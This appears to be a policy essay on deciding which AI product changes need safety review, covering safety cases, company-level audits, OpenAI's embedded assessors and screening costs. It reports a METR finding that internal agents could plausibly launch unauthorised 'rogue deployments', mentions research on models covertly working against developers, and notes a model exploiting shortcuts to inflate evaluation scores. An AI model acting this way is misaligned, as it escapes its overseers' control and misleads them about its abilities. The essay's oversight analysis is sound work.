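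AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, takes a different approach in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It welcomes OpenAI's coverage of agentic systems but doesn't discuss retesting a product after release. It says OpenAI has rushed evaluations to finish them before a launch, and calls delaying deployment "costly and usually unnecessary". If OpenAI isn't going to delay, AI Lab Watch would rather it kept a safety buffer than tried to finish every evaluation before release. That is reasonable for capability tests, but a buffer on test scores does nothing when a feature removes an approval step that the safeguards relied on.

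### Safety cases for a whole deployed system

If a developer wrote a safety case for a whole product, including its tools and permissions, the developer could use it to decide which changes need a review.

Suppose a company argues that its bookkeeping agent can't cause a severe loss. The argument depends on three written claims:

- The agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list.
- A person approves every payment above $1,000.
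- A monitor can stop the agent within a minute.

If the product team wants to drop the approval step, that change would contradict the second claim. The company would have to repair the argument before launching the change, perhaps by showing that the list and the monitor are enough on their own. This applies even though the model is the same, and nobody has to decide whether the change is "material" in general. A change that contradicts none of the claims, such as a new colour scheme, needs no review.

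Stelling and colleagues list three usual arguments in safety cases for frontier AI: that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that controls would prevent harm even if it had them, and that it is unlikely to attempt harm. Product changes could most obviously undermine the argument about controls. A case that relied only on a lack of ability would still hold after most new features were added, as someone who favours testing the model once would expect.

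This method works only if developers write down specific assumptions. A vague claim, such as that the agent has appropriate oversight, could still seem true after nearly every approval step had been removed. Few developers are specific. Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks' plans for preventing loss of control and found that only Google DeepMind explicitly recognised that its measures would depend on assumptions, and it didn't spell them out for each measure. Google also says that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which leaves the decision with its staff.

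OpenAI has proposed safety cases for continuing frontier training runs, not for launching products. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Some parts of a safety case for a product might be easier to make, because many of its claims would be about ordinary software, such as whether a payment limit works, but claims about the model's behaviour would be just as hard to prove.

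### Reviewing the company instead of each model

In the 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper that criticised rules aimed at models, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company that develops frontier AI rather than each model. This would avoid arguments about whether a memory feature turns an old model into a "substantially modified" one, because the company would have the same duties either way. A regulator could ask how the company decides which features to review, then examine its records for a sample of launches.

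METR has tried a voluntary form of company-level review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR calls the exercise "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies released. The report concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't have made these deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

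METR covered only the companies' internal use of AI, not customer products. Its approach would partly suit those products, because a reviewer who looks at a whole company can notice when ten small changes add up to a large one. But if METR repeats the exercise late in the year, as it tentatively plans, a feature launched in April could go more than six months without outside review.

The pilot also shows how much an evaluator depends on the companies' cooperation. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, any time before approving the use of its private information. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A law could remove the option to withdraw, but rules for the company as a whole can still be too general to affect a particular launch. For example, a company might have an excellent written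 risk process and never apply it to a new browser agent.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations would assess its work from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. None of them appears to have a remit to review product launches. OpenAI's announcement says the first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

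| Assessor | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a separate test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training |

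Their findings could still matter to customers. For example, if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss deception, it would mean that products built on the tested models were less safe than they seemed. But none of these tasks would prompt anyone to check whether a new memory feature had weakened a safeguard.

OpenAI leaves room for outside product reviews in other third-party work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says this work will "primarily evaluate deployed or soon to be deployed models" or review public documents. This wording still refers to models, and an assessor would review a "soon to be deployed" model before launch, not when the company added a tool six months later.

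The assessors also work within limits that OpenAI helps set. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff get six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

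Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves research staff in many cases and can choose which employees they speak to. It also notes that METR's work is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October. Transluce itself says it doesn't have access comparable to an employee's, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. For product launches, these limits matter less than what the assessments cover. Even with complete access to a training run, METR wouldn't learn what permissions a product team plans to change next month.

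### What full reviews would cost

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that in-depth tests of a model near a threshold can take a few days to a couple of weeks. Outside assessments can take much longer. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, or 24 person-months, assessing whether models covertly work against their developers. The financial cost is harder to estimate. ARC Prize's best runs of GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds cost about $19,000 and $26,000, and a full review involves many tests.

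Microsoft's review figures are the best indication of how often agent products ship. It reviewed nearly 2,500 products and features in a year, and about 30% of them involved agents. That is roughly 750 a year, or 14 a week. Many were probably minor, and a smaller developer would have fewer.

If one team spent five working days fully reviewing each of the 750, Microsoft would need 3,750 team-days a year. A team works about 230 days a year, so the reviews would occupy about 16 teams full-time. Microsoft would struggle to find that many people who can judge a biological weapons test, and most of their work would be on features that couldn't plausibly help anyone build a weapon.

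A two-step design costs much less. For *N* product changes, the total is:

N × (s + q × F)

Here *s* is the time a quick screen takes, *F* is the time a full review takes, and *q* is the share of changes that go on to a full review. If a screen takes half a day and 4% of the 750 changes go on to a full review, the screens take 375 team-days and the 30 full reviews take 150. The total is 525 team-days, or 14% of the time it would take to fully review every change.

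Developers already evaluate models in two steps. OpenAI runs automated evaluations and orders deep dives when the results leave doubt. Google's early-warning tests work similarly, with further assessments when needed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). METR's template for developers that haven't reached the frontier begins with "preliminary, low-cost evaluations". Running a screen at every significant product launch would be new.

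### What a cheap screen can miss

A company could test often and still learn little if its tests were shallow. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from AISI's simulated cyberattacks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A half-day screen with a small token budget could therefore clear a system that becomes dangerous when it runs overnight.

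Quick automated tests can also overstate what a system can do. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people checked the results and found that the model had sometimes exploited shortcuts instead of doing the task. In a two-step design, an error like this would trigger an unnecessary full review but wouldn't let a dangerous feature through.

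A fixed set of tests may be more useful for comparisons than for absolute judgements. In a study described in December 2026, OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. OpenAI compared models, not scaffolds, but the result gives some reason to compare scores on the same quick tests before and after a product change.

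Capability tests of any length would miss a change in permissions, so the screen also needs a short questionnaire about tools, permissions and memory. Answering it takes minutes and doesn't depend on a token budget.

Suppose that 10 of the 750 features need stronger safeguards and the screen sends only eight of the 10 to a full review. The company could make the screen more cautious, so that it refers 10% of features instead of 4%. The total would rise to 750 team-days, which is still a fifth of the work of fully reviewing every feature, so a company can tolerate a fair number of false alarms.

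The Frontier Model Forum treats the reversibility of a deployment as a factor in when to test, and AI Lab Watch argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse of a hosted model before large-scale misuse occurs. A company could therefore release a doubtful but easily reversible feature to a small group while the full review continues. It shouldn't do this with open weights or with an agent that makes irreversible payments.

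The number of dangerous features the screen misses is the hardest figure to know. To estimate it, the company could fully review 15 randomly chosen cleared features each year, which would take 75 team-days. Fifteen is too few to measure a rare failure precisely, but if even one of them needed stronger safeguards, the company would know that its screen was much too lenient.
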